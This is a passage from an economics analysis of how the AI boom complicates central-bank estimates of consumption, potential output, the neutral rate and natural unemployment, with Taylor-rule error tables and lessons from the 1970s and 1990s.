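The short-run effects come from changes in income, government transfers, household credit, the S&P 500 and unemployment. The long-run level is the consumption that households' income and wealth would normally support, and s is the speed at which consumption moves towards it. The model treats the wealth of the richest fifth by income separately, because those households spend less of each extra dollar. Suppose, using invented numbers, that higher share prices lift the long-run level from 100 to 102 and that s is 10% a quarter. Consumption then rises by 0.2 in the next quarter, 0.18 in the one after, and so on. Spending in 2025 could therefore still have been catching up with the share-price gains of 2023 and 2024.

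Bigot and Espic estimated the model on data from 1990 to 2019 and then applied it to 2025, which assumes that households still react to wealth as they did before the pandemic. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Share prices rise when investors expect a strong economy, and the same expectation may lead households to spend more, whether or not they own shares. The model would attribute some of that spending to wealth. The paper gives no margin of error for the result and doesn't separate AI shares from other shares, or from other kinds of wealth such as houses.

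Other estimates are mostly lower. Oxford Economics' *US Consumers still riding the “wealth effect” coattails* (2025) attributes almost a third of the rise in consumer spending since the start of the pandemic to wealth. The accounting firm RSM estimates that each dollar of stock market gains leads to only 1.2–1.7 cents of spending, and that a 10% rise in share prices added 0.3–0.4% to consumption. On the same basis, the rise of about 16% in share prices in 2025 would add 0.5–0.6%, roughly half of what Bigot and Espic found. A Federal Reserve study by Beach, Gamber and Moran, which Bigot and Espic cite as their reason for separating rich households from the rest, gives a smaller figure still. According to RSM, it found that the top fifth, who own 87% of all shares and mutual funds, spend 0.65 cents for each dollar of shares.

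If wealth had driven consumption so strongly, rich households' spending should have grown faster than everyone else's. Economists disagree about whether it has. Fortune (2026) reports calculations by Moody's that since the pandemic spending has grown by 8.3% for the top fifth of households and 4.5% for everyone else, with inflation at 3.9%. But Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026) finds that the top fifth's share of consumption has stayed at about 40% for 25 years, and that in 2025 these households grew more cautious and put more money into liquid assets. In *The US consumer still has some gas left in the tank*, Pallotti of the bank Lombard Odier also sees consumption growth as fairly evenly spread, which would make the economy less exposed to a fall in share prices.

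Rising wealth almost certainly supported consumption in 2025, but attributing half of consumption growth to it is near the top of the plausible range. A contribution of around half a percentage point would fit more of the evidence than a full point.

### Why wealth-driven spending looks like lasting income

The consumption figures do not distinguish between a restaurant meal paid for out of wages and one paid for out of share-price gains. If an analyst assumes that steady growth in spending reflects steady growth in earnings, the forecast will be too high once share prices level off, even if they don't fall. A rise in wealth adds to growth only while households are still adjusting to it. Real household wealth grew by 5% in 2025. In Econbrowser's example for 2026, wealth stays flat, which would take a fall of only about 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December, and consumption growth is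 about a percentage point lower as a result. That calculation relies on Bigot and Espic's estimate, and with RSM's the loss would be much smaller.

A low saving rate can be a sign that shareholders are spending their capital gains, because the national accounts don't count those gains as income. A household that earns 100 and spends 95 saves 5%. If its shares rise in value and it spends one more, its saving rate falls to 4%, although it is richer than before. The US saving rate was only 3.6% in September 2026. It rose to 4.1% in October, when incomes jumped and real spending stalled, according to Brown. A low rate could also reflect poorer households saving less because inflation is eroding their real incomes, a strain that some Fed officials noted in July, and the aggregate figure can't separate the two explanations.

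Households may be right to spend out of their wealth. If AI companies earn the profits that investors expect, the gains are real and their owners can afford to keep spending them. A central bank would have to know whether investors' expectations are correct to know how long the demand will last.

Interest rates also have some effect on AI-related demand through share prices. Shares make up nearly 40% of gross household wealth in the United States, compared with 15% in France, and Bigot and Espic argue that higher rates therefore affect American consumers quickly, by lowering share prices. A rate increase could reduce spending by owners of AI shares even if it left orders for servers unchanged. Rising share prices also raise measured inflation through portfolio-management fees, so a fall in share prices would lower both consumption and measured inflation.

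## How AI shifts estimates of potential output, the neutral rate and natural unemployment

Even with perfect data on spending and prices, a central bank would have to judge them against potential output, the neutral rate and the natural rate of unemployment. Economists infer these benchmarks from how output, prices, interest rates and jobs have moved together in the past, and AI may be changing those relationships. It will probably raise potential output by an uncertain amount, but it could push the neutral rate and the natural rate of unemployment up or down.

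### What AI could add to potential output

One common method builds potential output from the economy's inputs:

potential growth = labour share × growth in hours + capital share × growth in capital + growth in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. Suppose that workers receive 60% of national income, hours grow by 0.5% a year, capital by 2.5% and TFP by 0.7%. Potential output then grows by 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.7 = 2.0% a year, the pace Fed officials assume for the longer run. AI can affect all three terms, because data centres add to capital, automation changes how much people work, and better methods raise TFP. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, it also includes any error in the figures for output, hours and capital.

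Aldasoro and colleagues collected six estimates of how much AI will add to annual TFP growth and found a median of about 0.5 percentage points. In the example, that would raise potential growth to 2.5%. After five years, potential output would be about 2.5% higher than officials would estimate if they ignored AI. If they judged the economy to be 1% above potential, it would actually be about 1.5% below.

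According to the annex by Aldasoro and colleagues, the six estimates range from close to zero, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to almost a full point, by Goldman Sachs in 2023. Studies of this kind often multiply a few uncertain numbers, such as the share of work that AI can do, the share of that work for which companies will find AI profitable, and the cost saving. With invented values of 20%, 25% and 25%, the gain is 1.25% over a decade, or about 0.1 points a year. Doubling all three gives 10%, or about one point a year. Moderate disagreement about each number can therefore produce the whole range.

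Four of the six studies date from 2023 or 2024. AI can now complete much longer tasks, at least in software, so these studies may underestimate what it can do. They could still be right about the economy if companies are slow to adopt AI.

The median also applies only to rich economies, because all six studies cover the United States, the euro area or the G7. The World Bank puts the world's potential growth at 3.6% a year in the 2000s, 2.8% in the 2010s and about 2.2% in this decade, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*. An extra half a percentage point would almost reverse the decline since the 2010s, but only if poorer countries gained as much as rich ones.

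AI could also make up for some of the workers that ageing countries are losing. But Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, finds that AI and robots can most easily replace workers in industries with young workforces, such as finance, and have less scope to do so in agriculture and health care, where workers are older. An estimate of potential output that just adds automated work to the labour supply would miss shortages in the industries with older workers.

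How long the extra growth lasts matters as much as its size. Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post by the New York Fed economist Simone Lenzu, distinguishes a one-time rise in the level of output from a lasting increase in its growth rate. If AI raises potential output by 5% over ten years and then has no further effect, growth is about half a percentage point higher for that decade only. During the decade, the figures would look the same as if growth had risen permanently.

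### Has productivity already risen?

Studies of individual tasks often find that AI cuts the time needed by 20–50%, according to the BIS annual report, yet its effect on whole economies has been hard to detect. One reason is that most jobs combine many tasks. If a programmer spends a third of the week writing code and AI halves that time, the programmer saves a sixth of the week. The company gains even less if finished code waits for a security review that takes as long as before.

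Soto and colleagues looked for AI's effect on productivity by sorting US industries into three groups according to their exposure to AI. Information, finance, and professional and business services were the most exposed, while construction, utilities, transport and hospitality were among the least. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, but the trends in all three groups have changed little. If AI were already raising productivity substantially, the most exposed group's lead in growth should be widening.

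The BIS annual report does find larger productivity gains in the more exposed US sectors in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Its calculation controls for each sector's initial productivity but not for its earlier productivity growth, so the result could reflect the older difference that the Fed economists found. The report measures exposure by the share of data scientists among a sector's employees, which may partly identify sectors that were always quick to adopt technology.

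Across 19 advanced economies, Aldasoro and colleagues find that countries better prepared for AI in 2023 had faster labour productivity growth over the next two years. This is weak evidence too, since such countries differ in many other ways. The consultancy Capital Economics concluded in September 2026 that Britain's recent productivity revival came mainly from weak growth in hours worked, with little sign of a widespread boost from AI. Output per hour rises when companies hire fewer people for the same output, whatever the reason.

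The same caution applies to the United States. Quarterly rates published by 25 November 2026 imply that GDP grew by about 2.3% over the year to the third quarter. Output per hour would have risen by 1.8% if total hours had grown by 0.5%, and by 2.3% if hours had stayed flat. Data for a single quarter are even less informative. BEA's November revision of third-quarter GDP raised the implied growth in output per hour by about 0.9 points from the October release, with no change in actual productivity.

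### The productivity J-curve

New technology can make measured productivity fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021. A company that adopts AI has to train staff, clean up its data and reorganise its work. This effort is an investment because it pays off for years, but the national accounts record little of it.

A hypothetical company produces 100 units of output from 100 hours of work each year. For two years, its staff spend 10 of those hours on reorganisation. Each 10 hours of reorganisation raises output by 3 units in every later year.

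| Year | Hours spent on reorganisation | Recorded output | Output including reorganisation | Recorded productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 93 | 103 | 93 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 100 |

Recorded productivity is too low in years 1 and 2 because the statistics don't count the reorganisation that the staff produce as output. It is too high in year 3 because they don't count the reorganisation as capital either, so the 6 extra units, which are the return on 20 hours of earlier investment, look like a productivity gain. True TFP, which counts reorganisation as both output and capital, hasn't changed.

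An official who saw recorded output fall by 10% in year 1 might conclude that the company had idle workers, although everyone was working full time. When recorded output jumps by 14% in year 3, the official could mistake this for overheating, or for a new trend that raises potential output every year.

The J-curve may explain why large investment in AI has so far come with little change in productivity trends. But productivity would also be weak if the gains were never going to arrive. Economists can test the theory only if they can measure the hidden investment directly, for example from spending on training and consultants. Liberty Street Economics places today's economy near the bottom of the curve, with a question mark.

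Uncertainty about potential growth makes the output gap harder to estimate. If output grows by 3% a year for three years, it rises about 3 percentage points relative to potential if potential growth is 2%, but doesn't rise relative to potential if AI has raised potential growth to 3%. Lenzu warns that the two cases can look identical in the data for years. Inflation would normally help distinguish them, but in 2026 oil, tariffs and scarce memory chips were also raising prices.

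### What moves the neutral rate

The neutral rate is the interest rate that balances saving and investment when the economy is at its potential. AI companies want to build data centres with borrowed money and with profits they would otherwise lend out. The neutral rate then has to rise until other companies invest less or households save more.

The effect on the neutral rate depends on total investment, and other investment may be falling while AI investment rises. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concludes that spending on data centres pushes rates up but that weaker housing investment offsets this for now. Weaker housing investment offsets the effect on the neutral rate only if it has a cause other than high interest rates, such as high house prices. If high interest rates are the cause, the housing slump is part of how the economy adjusts to a higher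 neutral rate, not evidence that the neutral rate is unchanged.

Expected growth works through saving. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so it takes a higher interest rate to persuade them. A standard formula is:

neutral rate = impatience + s × growth in consumption per person

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and s measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. If AI raises expected growth by 0.5 percentage points, the neutral rate rises by 0.5 points when s is 1 and by 1 point when s is 2. The increase lasts only as long as the faster growth does, so a one-time rise in the level of output raises the neutral rate only temporarily.

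PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* disputes this account and finds little evidence for the popular view that productivity, growth and the neutral rate are linked. The link is looser than the formula suggests, because many households can't borrow against future income and few plan decades ahead.

AI could lower the neutral rate by moving income from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it. In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100, workers receive 60 and spend 95% of it, while owners receive 40 and spend 60%. Together they spend 81. If automation moves 5 from workers to owners, total spending falls to 79.25. Unless investment rises by 1.75 to make up the difference, the central bank has to lower interest rates to keep everyone employed.

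*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which automation raises potential output but may reduce demand so much that it causes a slump, which lower interest rates can turn into a boom. Reuters reports that Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard expects the reverse, because he thinks AI will mostly help workers do their existing jobs and that they will then win a larger share of income. He also shows that the wage share has moved closely with estimates of the neutral rate, but this is suggestive at best, because both fell for decades and any two falling series will appear related.

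Because money moves across borders, AI can raise a country's interest rate without raising its growth. Silicon Continent's *r without g* makes this argument about Europe, drawing on work by Adrien Auclert and three co-authors that treats the long-run real rate as a price set in a world market for assets. If American data centres attract savings from around the world, the neutral rate rises in Europe too, even if European companies adopt AI slowly. A central bank that estimated its neutral rate from domestic growth alone would then underestimate it. Lesetja Kganyago, the governor of South Africa's central bank, said in October that the neutral rate was already higher but that he couldn't tell by how much, according to 凤凰网's *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026).

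### The BIS scenarios to 2040 and beyond

The BIS annual report combines these opposing forces in one model. In it, machines can take over a growing share of tasks, workers spend more of their income than capital owners do, and companies invest in further automation only if they expect it to be profitable. The model produces four scenarios, which differ in how far automation can go and how much innovation depends on consumer spending.

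| Scenario | Growth in output | Workers' share of income | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Smaller fall than below, or none | Stays at its level before AI |
| Bounded productivity boost | Rises permanently by a fixed margin | Smaller fall than below, or none | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its level before AI |

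In the bottleneck scenario, AI takes over more tasks and workers lose income, so the market for consumer goods shrinks. Companies foresee this and stop investing in the next round of automation, because too few people could buy what it would produce. Productivity growth then stalls, even though the technology could raise productivity further. A separate paper, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), develops the argument. Governments could weaken the bottleneck by taxing capital owners and supporting displaced workers, who would then keep spending.

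The BIS assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. It notes that even the modest-sounding second one, a permanent rise in trend growth, hasn't happened since the Industrial Revolution. It shows the neutral rates for 2040 as bars on a scale from 0 to 2%, without printed values, so the four rates differ by at most two percentage points. The St. Louis Fed's six estimates for the end of 2025 differ by about that much, so uncertainty about the present neutral rate is at least about as large as the difference between the AI scenarios in this model.

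The neutral rate rises at first in three of the four scenarios, including the one in which it later falls. A central bank could correctly detect the early rise, treat it as permanent, and keep interest rates too high once the bottleneck pushed the neutral rate down. The BIS says the rate's direction depends on three things, none of which is yet known: how much AI profits rely on consumer demand, how quickly competition reduces those profits, and how fast AI products and equipment become obsolete.

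### Why an expected boom raises inflation first

In standard models, an expected boom is inflationary because people try to spend some of their future income now. Suppose a household earns 100 this year, expects 110 next year, and wants to spend about 105 in each. If every household does this, people want to buy 105 this year from an economy that can produce only 100. Prices rise, unless imports fill the gap or the central bank raises interest rates enough to persuade people to wait.

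The interest rate that brings spending back to 100 is the new, higher neutral rate. In these models, expected productivity gains therefore raise inflation mainly if the central bank doesn't raise its interest rate along with the neutral rate. Hernández de Cos (2026) said in June, in *Strengthening foundations for the future*, that inflation will probably rise if the neutral rate rises and monetary policy doesn't keep up, and will probably fall if the neutral rate falls and policy doesn't follow.

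The direction depends on what people expect, as a few invented cases show.

| Case | Output the economy can produce this year | Spending at an unchanged interest rate | Pressure on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households expect gains next year | 100 | 105 | Up |
| Gains arrive without warning | 105 | 102 | Down |
| Households fear losing their jobs | 100 | 98 | Down |

In a keynote speech, Gambacorta, a co-author of the BIS bulletin, described the second case, in which AI could lower inflation at first if people don't fully anticipate the productivity gain. In the bulletin, both cases with downward pressure on prices are possible, but the expected effect on inflation is weaker or even reversed if the boom exceeds expectations or worried households save more.

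Lane's objection that households can't foresee such gains therefore counts heavily against the first case, but less so when applied to companies. AI firms order data centres years before anyone knows what the computing power will earn, and that spending raises demand even if households have no view about productivity. Liberty Street Economics adds that costs can rise too, because companies have to pay for reorganisation and new systems before they become more efficient. AI can thus raise inflation early without the foresight that the standard models assume, though probably by less than those models predict.

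### Unemployment in countries better prepared for AI

Economists usually estimate the natural rate of unemployment by looking for the level at which wage growth and inflation hold steady. Two findings in the BIS bulletin have raised the question of whether AI is changing that level.

Aldasoro and colleagues split countries by the index of AI preparedness. From 2023 to 2025, unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points in the better-prepared countries and stayed flat in the others. Within the United States, employment grew by about 0.8 percentage points less in sectors highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. That shortfall is about 0.4 points a year if the period starts in the third quarter of 2023, as in the bulletin's text, or 0.8 if it starts a year later, as in the notes to its chart.

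If the rise in unemployment reflects slack, the unemployed have the skills companies need, but companies don't want to hire. The natural rate hasn't changed, and lower interest rates would help. If the rise comes from poorer matching, companies want to hire, but the unemployed lack the skills they need. The natural rate has then gone up, and lower interest rates would mainly raise wages and prices.

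Anthropic, the AI company, uses a model in which AI could easily raise the natural rate of unemployment. AI displaces people in office, sales and professional jobs, and some of them have to find work in occupations it doesn't directly affect, such as construction. A data centre builder may be short of electricians while copywriters nearby are looking for work. Retraining takes years, so the natural rate could stay higher for a while before coming back down.

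Job vacancies help to distinguish the two explanations. The figures here are again invented.

| | Unemployment | Vacancy rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.0% | 5.0% | |
| Slack | 4.75% | 4.2% | Companies want fewer workers |
| Poorer matching | 4.75% | 5.0% | Companies can't find suitable workers |

The Beveridge curve relates vacancies to unemployment. Slack moves an economy along the curve, while poorer matching shifts the curve outwards. The bulletin reports that the curve is steeper in better-prepared countries and considers this consistent with a skills mismatch caused by AI. But the annex by Aldasoro and colleagues links weaker matching to low preparedness, which is nearly the opposite. The slope is also the wrong measure, because it shows how much unemployment changes when vacancies fall, not whether the curve has shifted. With only seven countries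 in each group, and Canada and France among the less prepared, the comparison is weak evidence. The annex's charts show vacancies at or below their 2023 levels in both groups, which fits slack better than mismatch.

American wage growth slowed over the year to June 2026, which also suggests slack, or at least no rise in the natural rate. If the natural rate had risen while unemployment hardly moved, employers would have competed harder for suitable workers and wage growth would have picked up. But AI could also have caused the slowdown by making workers afraid to ask for higher pay. Such fear lowers the natural rate because unemployment can fall further before wage growth picks up. AI could therefore raise the natural rate through mismatch and lower it through weaker bargaining power at the same time.

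Neither finding shows that AI caused the weaker job growth. The preparedness index also covers innovation, regulation and labour market policies, so it partly measures how rich a country is and how its labour market works. Unemployment could have risen in high-scoring countries because of higher interest rates or because companies had hired too many people after the pandemic. Job growth in the exposed American sectors, which employ many data scientists, could have weakened for the same reasons, since technology companies in particular had expanded quickly before 2023. The sector comparison also can't measure the effect on total employment, because people who aren't hired in one sector may find work in another.

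Companies' plans are only slightly better evidence. Nearly 80% of firms told investors in recent earnings calls that they intended to automate more of their work and replace labour, according to the bulletin. Executives have good reason to promise investors lower costs, and these plans don't reduce hours worked until companies carry them out.

Data on individual workers offer a cleaner test. The asset manager State Street cites a 2025 study of Danish payroll records by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found no significant effect of AI on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT came out and ruled out effects larger than 2%. AI was far less capable in that period than in 2026, so the study is evidence against AI as the cause of the early part of the rise in unemployment but provides little evidence about the latest part.

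The effect may first appear among people who don't yet have a job. Soto and colleagues point to early evidence that AI affects young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. Total unemployment can stay low even so, because young people are a small part of the workforce and some stop looking for work. Those who aren't hired also miss the training they would have received in a first job, so the natural rate could rise years later, when employers can't find enough experienced staff.

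## How a misreading becomes a wrong interest rate

A misread statistic does harm only when it changes what a central bank does. The Taylor rule is a useful yardstick for the size of the resulting error. With Taylor's original weights, it is:

policy rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

Taylor put the neutral real rate at 2%. According to *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000), Taylor's rule attracted attention because it did well in tests on several economic models and matched what the Fed had done from 1987 to 1992. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, accepted such rules as a benchmark. But in *Risk and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Greenspan, 2004), he argued that no simple rule could have guided the Fed's response to the stock market crash of 1987 or the attacks of September 2001.

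### One error at a time

Core PCE inflation for the year to May 2026 was 3.4% as first published, and Goldman Sachs expected BEA's new methods to lower it to 3.2%. With a neutral real rate of 1.1% and output at its potential, the rule gives 1.1 + 3.4 + 0.7 = 5.2% for the first figure and 1.1 + 3.2 + 0.6 = 4.9% for the second. Lowering inflation by 0.2 points lowers the interest rate by 0.3 points because inflation enters the formula twice. Both results are far above the Fed's 3.5–3.75% range that summer, so officials were clearly not following the rule.

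| Misreading | Error in the rule's rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Core inflation read as 3.4% instead of 3.2% | +0.3 |
| Neutral rate put 0.5 points too low | −0.5 |
| Potential output put 1% too low | +0.5 |
| Natural rate of unemployment put 0.5 points too low | −0.5 |
| GDP put 0.3% too high | +0.15 |

The unemployment row uses Okun's law, a rule of thumb that output is about 2% below potential for each percentage point of unemployment above the natural rate. If officials put the natural rate 0.5 points too low, they overestimate slack by about 1% of output.

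The misreading in the GDP row is about the size of the revision to fourth-quarter 2025 GDP, which cut annualized growth from 1.4% to 0.2%. It changes the rule's interest rate by less than a quarter point, the normal size of a rate change. Output that the accounts always miss, such as Nvidia's design income, may not change the rate at all. Economists estimate potential output from the same accounts, so actual and potential output are both too low, and the gap between them can still be right.

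The benchmarks are a bigger problem because officials are so unsure of their values. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) reports 95% confidence intervals for the neutral rate that are 3–4 percentage points wide, and over 7 points wide if the rate can change unpredictably over time. Any error in the estimated neutral rate changes the policy rate by the same amount.

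The choice of price index can matter even more than its accuracy. Taylor measured inflation with the GDP deflator, which works reasonably well when a country's export prices are stable. In Korea the deflator rose by 21.9% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, so his version of the rule would have given a policy rate above 30%. With the Bank of Korea's consumer inflation forecast of 2.7%, the same formula gives about 3% plus the neutral rate. Nobody proposed a rate above 30%, but the example shows that a rule applied mechanically to an accurate statistic can produce a badly wrong interest rate.

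### Productivity pushes the right rate both ways

Suppose AI raises potential growth from 2% to 2.5% a year and the neutral rate by 0.5 points. If spending keeps up with potential output, the output gap doesn't change and the right policy rate rises by 0.5 points. If spending falls 1% short, the output gap offsets that increase and the right rate stays the same. If spending falls further short, the right rate is lower than before. Officials who agree about AI's effect on productivity can therefore disagree about whether to raise or cut rates if they judge spending differently.

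The same ambiguity applies to officials who miss the change altogether. They underestimate potential output by another 0.5% each year, and that error raises the rule's rate by a growing amount. They also underestimate the neutral rate, which lowers the rule's rate by a constant amount.

| Years after growth speeds up | Error from potential output | Error from the neutral rate | Total error (points) |
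|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | +1.25 | −0.5 | +0.75 |

So the same oversight leaves policy too loose at first and too tight later. The timing of the switch depends on how strongly the neutral rate reacts. If it rises by a full percentage point, policy stays too loose until the fourth year. In practice, officials would probably notice lower inflation than they expected and revise their estimates within five years.

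### Too loose or too tight

The two mistakes that Aldasoro and colleagues warn of cause damage in different ways. If a central bank leaves rates too low, cheap loans keep households and firms borrowing and spending. Companies run out of workers and capacity, pay more for both, and raise their prices. If people come to expect those increases, they build them into wages and contracts, and the central bank later has to raise rates more than it would have at the start.

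If the central bank instead raises rates too far, home buyers and firms that depend on credit cut back first. Their suppliers sell less and stop hiring, then lay people off. Axios describes this outcome as accidentally engineering a recession. Inflation falls, which can make the decision look right because officials can't observe how much the economy could have produced at lower rates.

*When AI Confuses the Central Banker*, a July 2026 opinion article in Fair Observer, adds that tight policy may discourage investment that would raise productivity. This danger is probably smaller for data centres than for the companies that have to adopt AI. Owners of AI servers hardly notice an extra percentage point of interest, but a medium-sized firm that needs a loan to reorganise its work might.

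### The 1970s: too much faith in potential output

Using revised data, Taylor found that the Fed had kept rates below what his rule prescribed through most of the 1970s, and concluded that following the rule would have prevented the decade's inflation. Orphanides, then an economist at the Fed, repeated the calculation for each quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1979, using figures that were public at the time. With those figures, the rule gave roughly the rates the Fed had set.

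| | Error in the figures of the time | Effect on the rule's rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Output gap about 2 points too low | −1 |
| Two years before inflation took off in 1974 | Inflation over 1 point too low | More than −1.5 |
| 1975 | Output gap over 10 points too low | More than −5 |

Faulty statistics explain part of this. By Orphanides's rough calculation, errors in recorded output account for as much as five points of the gap error in 1975. The rest came from overestimating potential output. The economy had grown by 4.2% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, and government economists assumed it could go on growing by 4% or slightly more. From 1970 to 1998, growth averaged 2.8% a year. They also assumed a natural rate of unemployment of 4%, which later estimates put at about 6%. Under Okun's law, with the multiplier of three that economists used then, that error of roughly two points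 amounts to about 6% of output.

These figures influenced votes. In August 1970 inflation was still over 4% and a recession was ending. The Fed's committee split six to six on whether to ease further, and the side that wanted easier policy prevailed. One governor argued that, on the staff's forecast, output would still be 5.5–6% below potential the following spring. The forecast of output was quite accurate, but the estimate of potential output he compared it with was not.

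The Taylor rule also shows how such a mistake can keep inflation high permanently. For inflation to hold steady, the real policy rate has to equal the neutral rate, so the last two terms of the rule must cancel out:

(inflation − 2) + perceived output gap = 0

If officials believe output is 6% below potential when it is really at potential, inflation settles at 8%. They see inflation that is too high and output that is too low, and under the rule the two offset each other.

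Misjudged data may not be the whole explanation. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) cites research on President Nixon's Oval Office tapes that documents strong pressure on the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to adopt policies contrary to his own earlier writings. It is also not entirely clear which estimates officials believed. *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, 2009) reopened that question using research on full employment that economists published during the period. The Fed did not always accept the official gap. During 1976 it kept its rate about two points above the rule, where the rule would have put it if the gap had been four points smaller. In January 1977 the government cut its estimate of potential output by four points.

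The parallel with the 1970s is closest if officials come to count on AI productivity gains that don't arrive. Their median estimate of longer-run growth was still 2.0% in June 2026, so they were not yet counting on such gains. Another difference is that productivity growth slowed in the 1970s and nobody noticed for years, whereas the question now is whether it has sped up.

Unemployment may be the better comparison. Suppose AI leaves many people with the wrong skills and raises the natural rate of unemployment from 4.2% to 5%, while officials still believe it is 4.2%. With an Okun multiplier of two, they would see slack equal to 1.6% of output where none existed and set interest rates 0.8 percentage points too low. If they never corrected the mistake, inflation would end up at 3.6%. That is much lower than in the 1970s, but it would be hard to distinguish from the inflation the United States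 already had.

### The 1990s: right about supply, then worried about demand

US productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, but official figures did not show it. The president's Council of Economic Advisers expected output per hour to grow by 1.2% a year from 1995 to 2002, and the data published in 1995 and 1996 seemed consistent with that forecast. Private forecasters raised their long-run estimates only in 2000. Anderson and Kliesen read the transcripts of the Fed's meetings and found that Greenspan persuaded his colleagues almost single-handedly that the data and models were missing something.

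He had two kinds of evidence. First, companies had been ordering unusual amounts of high-technology equipment since 1993, which suggested that they expected it to be profitable. Second, the published figures didn't fit together, because hourly pay and profit margins were both rising while prices were hardly moving. In a hypothetical example, if hourly pay rises by 4%, prices rise by 1.5% and margins don't shrink, labour costs per unit of output can't rise by much more than 1.5%. Output per hour must therefore grow by about 2.5%, even if the productivity statistics show something different.

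The Fed therefore let the economy grow faster than it would have if it had relied on past experience. By 2000, unemployment had fallen below 4% for the first time in three decades, and inflation had also fallen for much of the time that unemployment was falling. Orphanides and Williams think that the natural rate of unemployment fell markedly in the 1990s, and that the Fed might have caused deflation if it had relied on estimates of that rate made at the time.

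Greenspan then came to see the same productivity gains as a source of excess demand. In January 2000, he explained in *Technology and the economy* (Greenspan, 2000) that higher productivity had raised expected profits and therefore share prices, and that shareholders were spending part of their gains before the extra output existed. He estimated that rising share prices contributed about one percentage point of annual growth of a little over 4%. The country could meet the extra demand for a while with imports, immigrants and unemployed workers, but each had a limit. In April remarks published by the Federal Reserve (2000), he said demand had been outgrowing even the improved supply for four years. The Fed had begun raising rates in 1999 and reached 6.5% in May 2000.

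Investment in equipment and software started to fall in the middle of that year. McCarthy, in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, attributes the final surge largely to communications companies that greatly overestimated their future profits. According to Doms (2005) in *IT Investment*, the sharp contraction in IT investment in 2001 helped lead the economy into recession. The Fed cut its rate by 4.75 percentage points that year.

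Many of the investments had been bad ones anyway, so the rate increases only partly explain the bust. Greenspan later called it "almost surely an illusion" that a well-timed increase could have prevented the bubble without damaging the economy. His judgement about productivity proved correct, but investors who had paid too much for the expected gains still lost money.

Much of this account could describe 2026: expected profits lift share prices, shareholders spend, and official productivity figures may arrive too late to help. But the evidence that convinced Greenspan is missing, because prices show no sign of hidden productivity gains. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.5% over the year to June and core prices rose by about as much, so his check implies that output per hour would hardly have grown if profit margins and other costs had stayed the same. Productivity was probably growing faster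 than that, because tariffs, oil and memory chips raised other costs.

Conditions were also more favorable in the 1990s. Computers were getting cheaper, new capacity was opening up around the world, and the financial crisis of 1997–98 lowered energy prices. When the bust came, the Fed could cut rates quickly because, as Greenspan said, inflation and inflation expectations were low and stable. A central bank with core inflation of 3.3% would have less freedom to cut quickly. But it might need to do less to offset lost equipment orders, because many of those orders would have gone to Taiwan and Korea, though a fall in share prices would still hit American consumers directly.

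### Does it help to move gradually?

Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that a "gradual and data-dependent approach" may reduce the risk of error, but they give this advice in one sentence and don't support it with a model. The usual argument for caution goes back to Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, said Brainard's result was never far from his mind while he was at the Fed.

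A simplified version shows how it works. Inflation is g points above target. Each point on the interest rate lowers it by b points on average, but the true effect varies around b with a standard deviation of d. A large rate change therefore makes the outcome more uncertain as well as bringing inflation down. The change that minimises the expected squared miss is:

rate change = b × g / (b² + d²)

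Suppose inflation is 1 point too high and a 1-point rate increase is expected to lower it by 0.5 points (b). If that effect is certain, the best increase is 2 points. If the effect has a standard deviation (d) of 0.25, the best increase falls to 1.6 points. The Banque de France illustrates the idea with Powell's comparison to a doctor who starts with "a somewhat smaller dose" of a medicine whose strength is unknown.

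Brainard's argument supports the bulletin only in part, because it is about uncertainty over what a rate change will do. That uncertainty is a real problem in the AI boom, when housing reacts strongly to interest rates and data centres hardly at all. But the bulletin is mostly about uncertainty over where the economy stands, which doesn't by itself call for smaller rate changes. In the simplest models, a central bank should act on its best estimate of the output gap as if it were certain. It should respond less to a noisy estimate only if the estimate doesn't already allow for the noise.

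Uncertainty can even justify larger steps. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, showed this for uncertainty about the persistence of inflation, meaning how much of it carries over from one period to the next. In a worked example from Tetlow (2018), *The Monetary Policy Response to Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, policymakers believe the carry-over is between 0.76 and 1, with 0.88 as their best guess. If that share of excess inflation carried over each quarter, a one-point jump would shrink after a year to about a third of a point at 0.76 and to 0.6 at 0.88. At 1, it would never fade unless the central bank acted.

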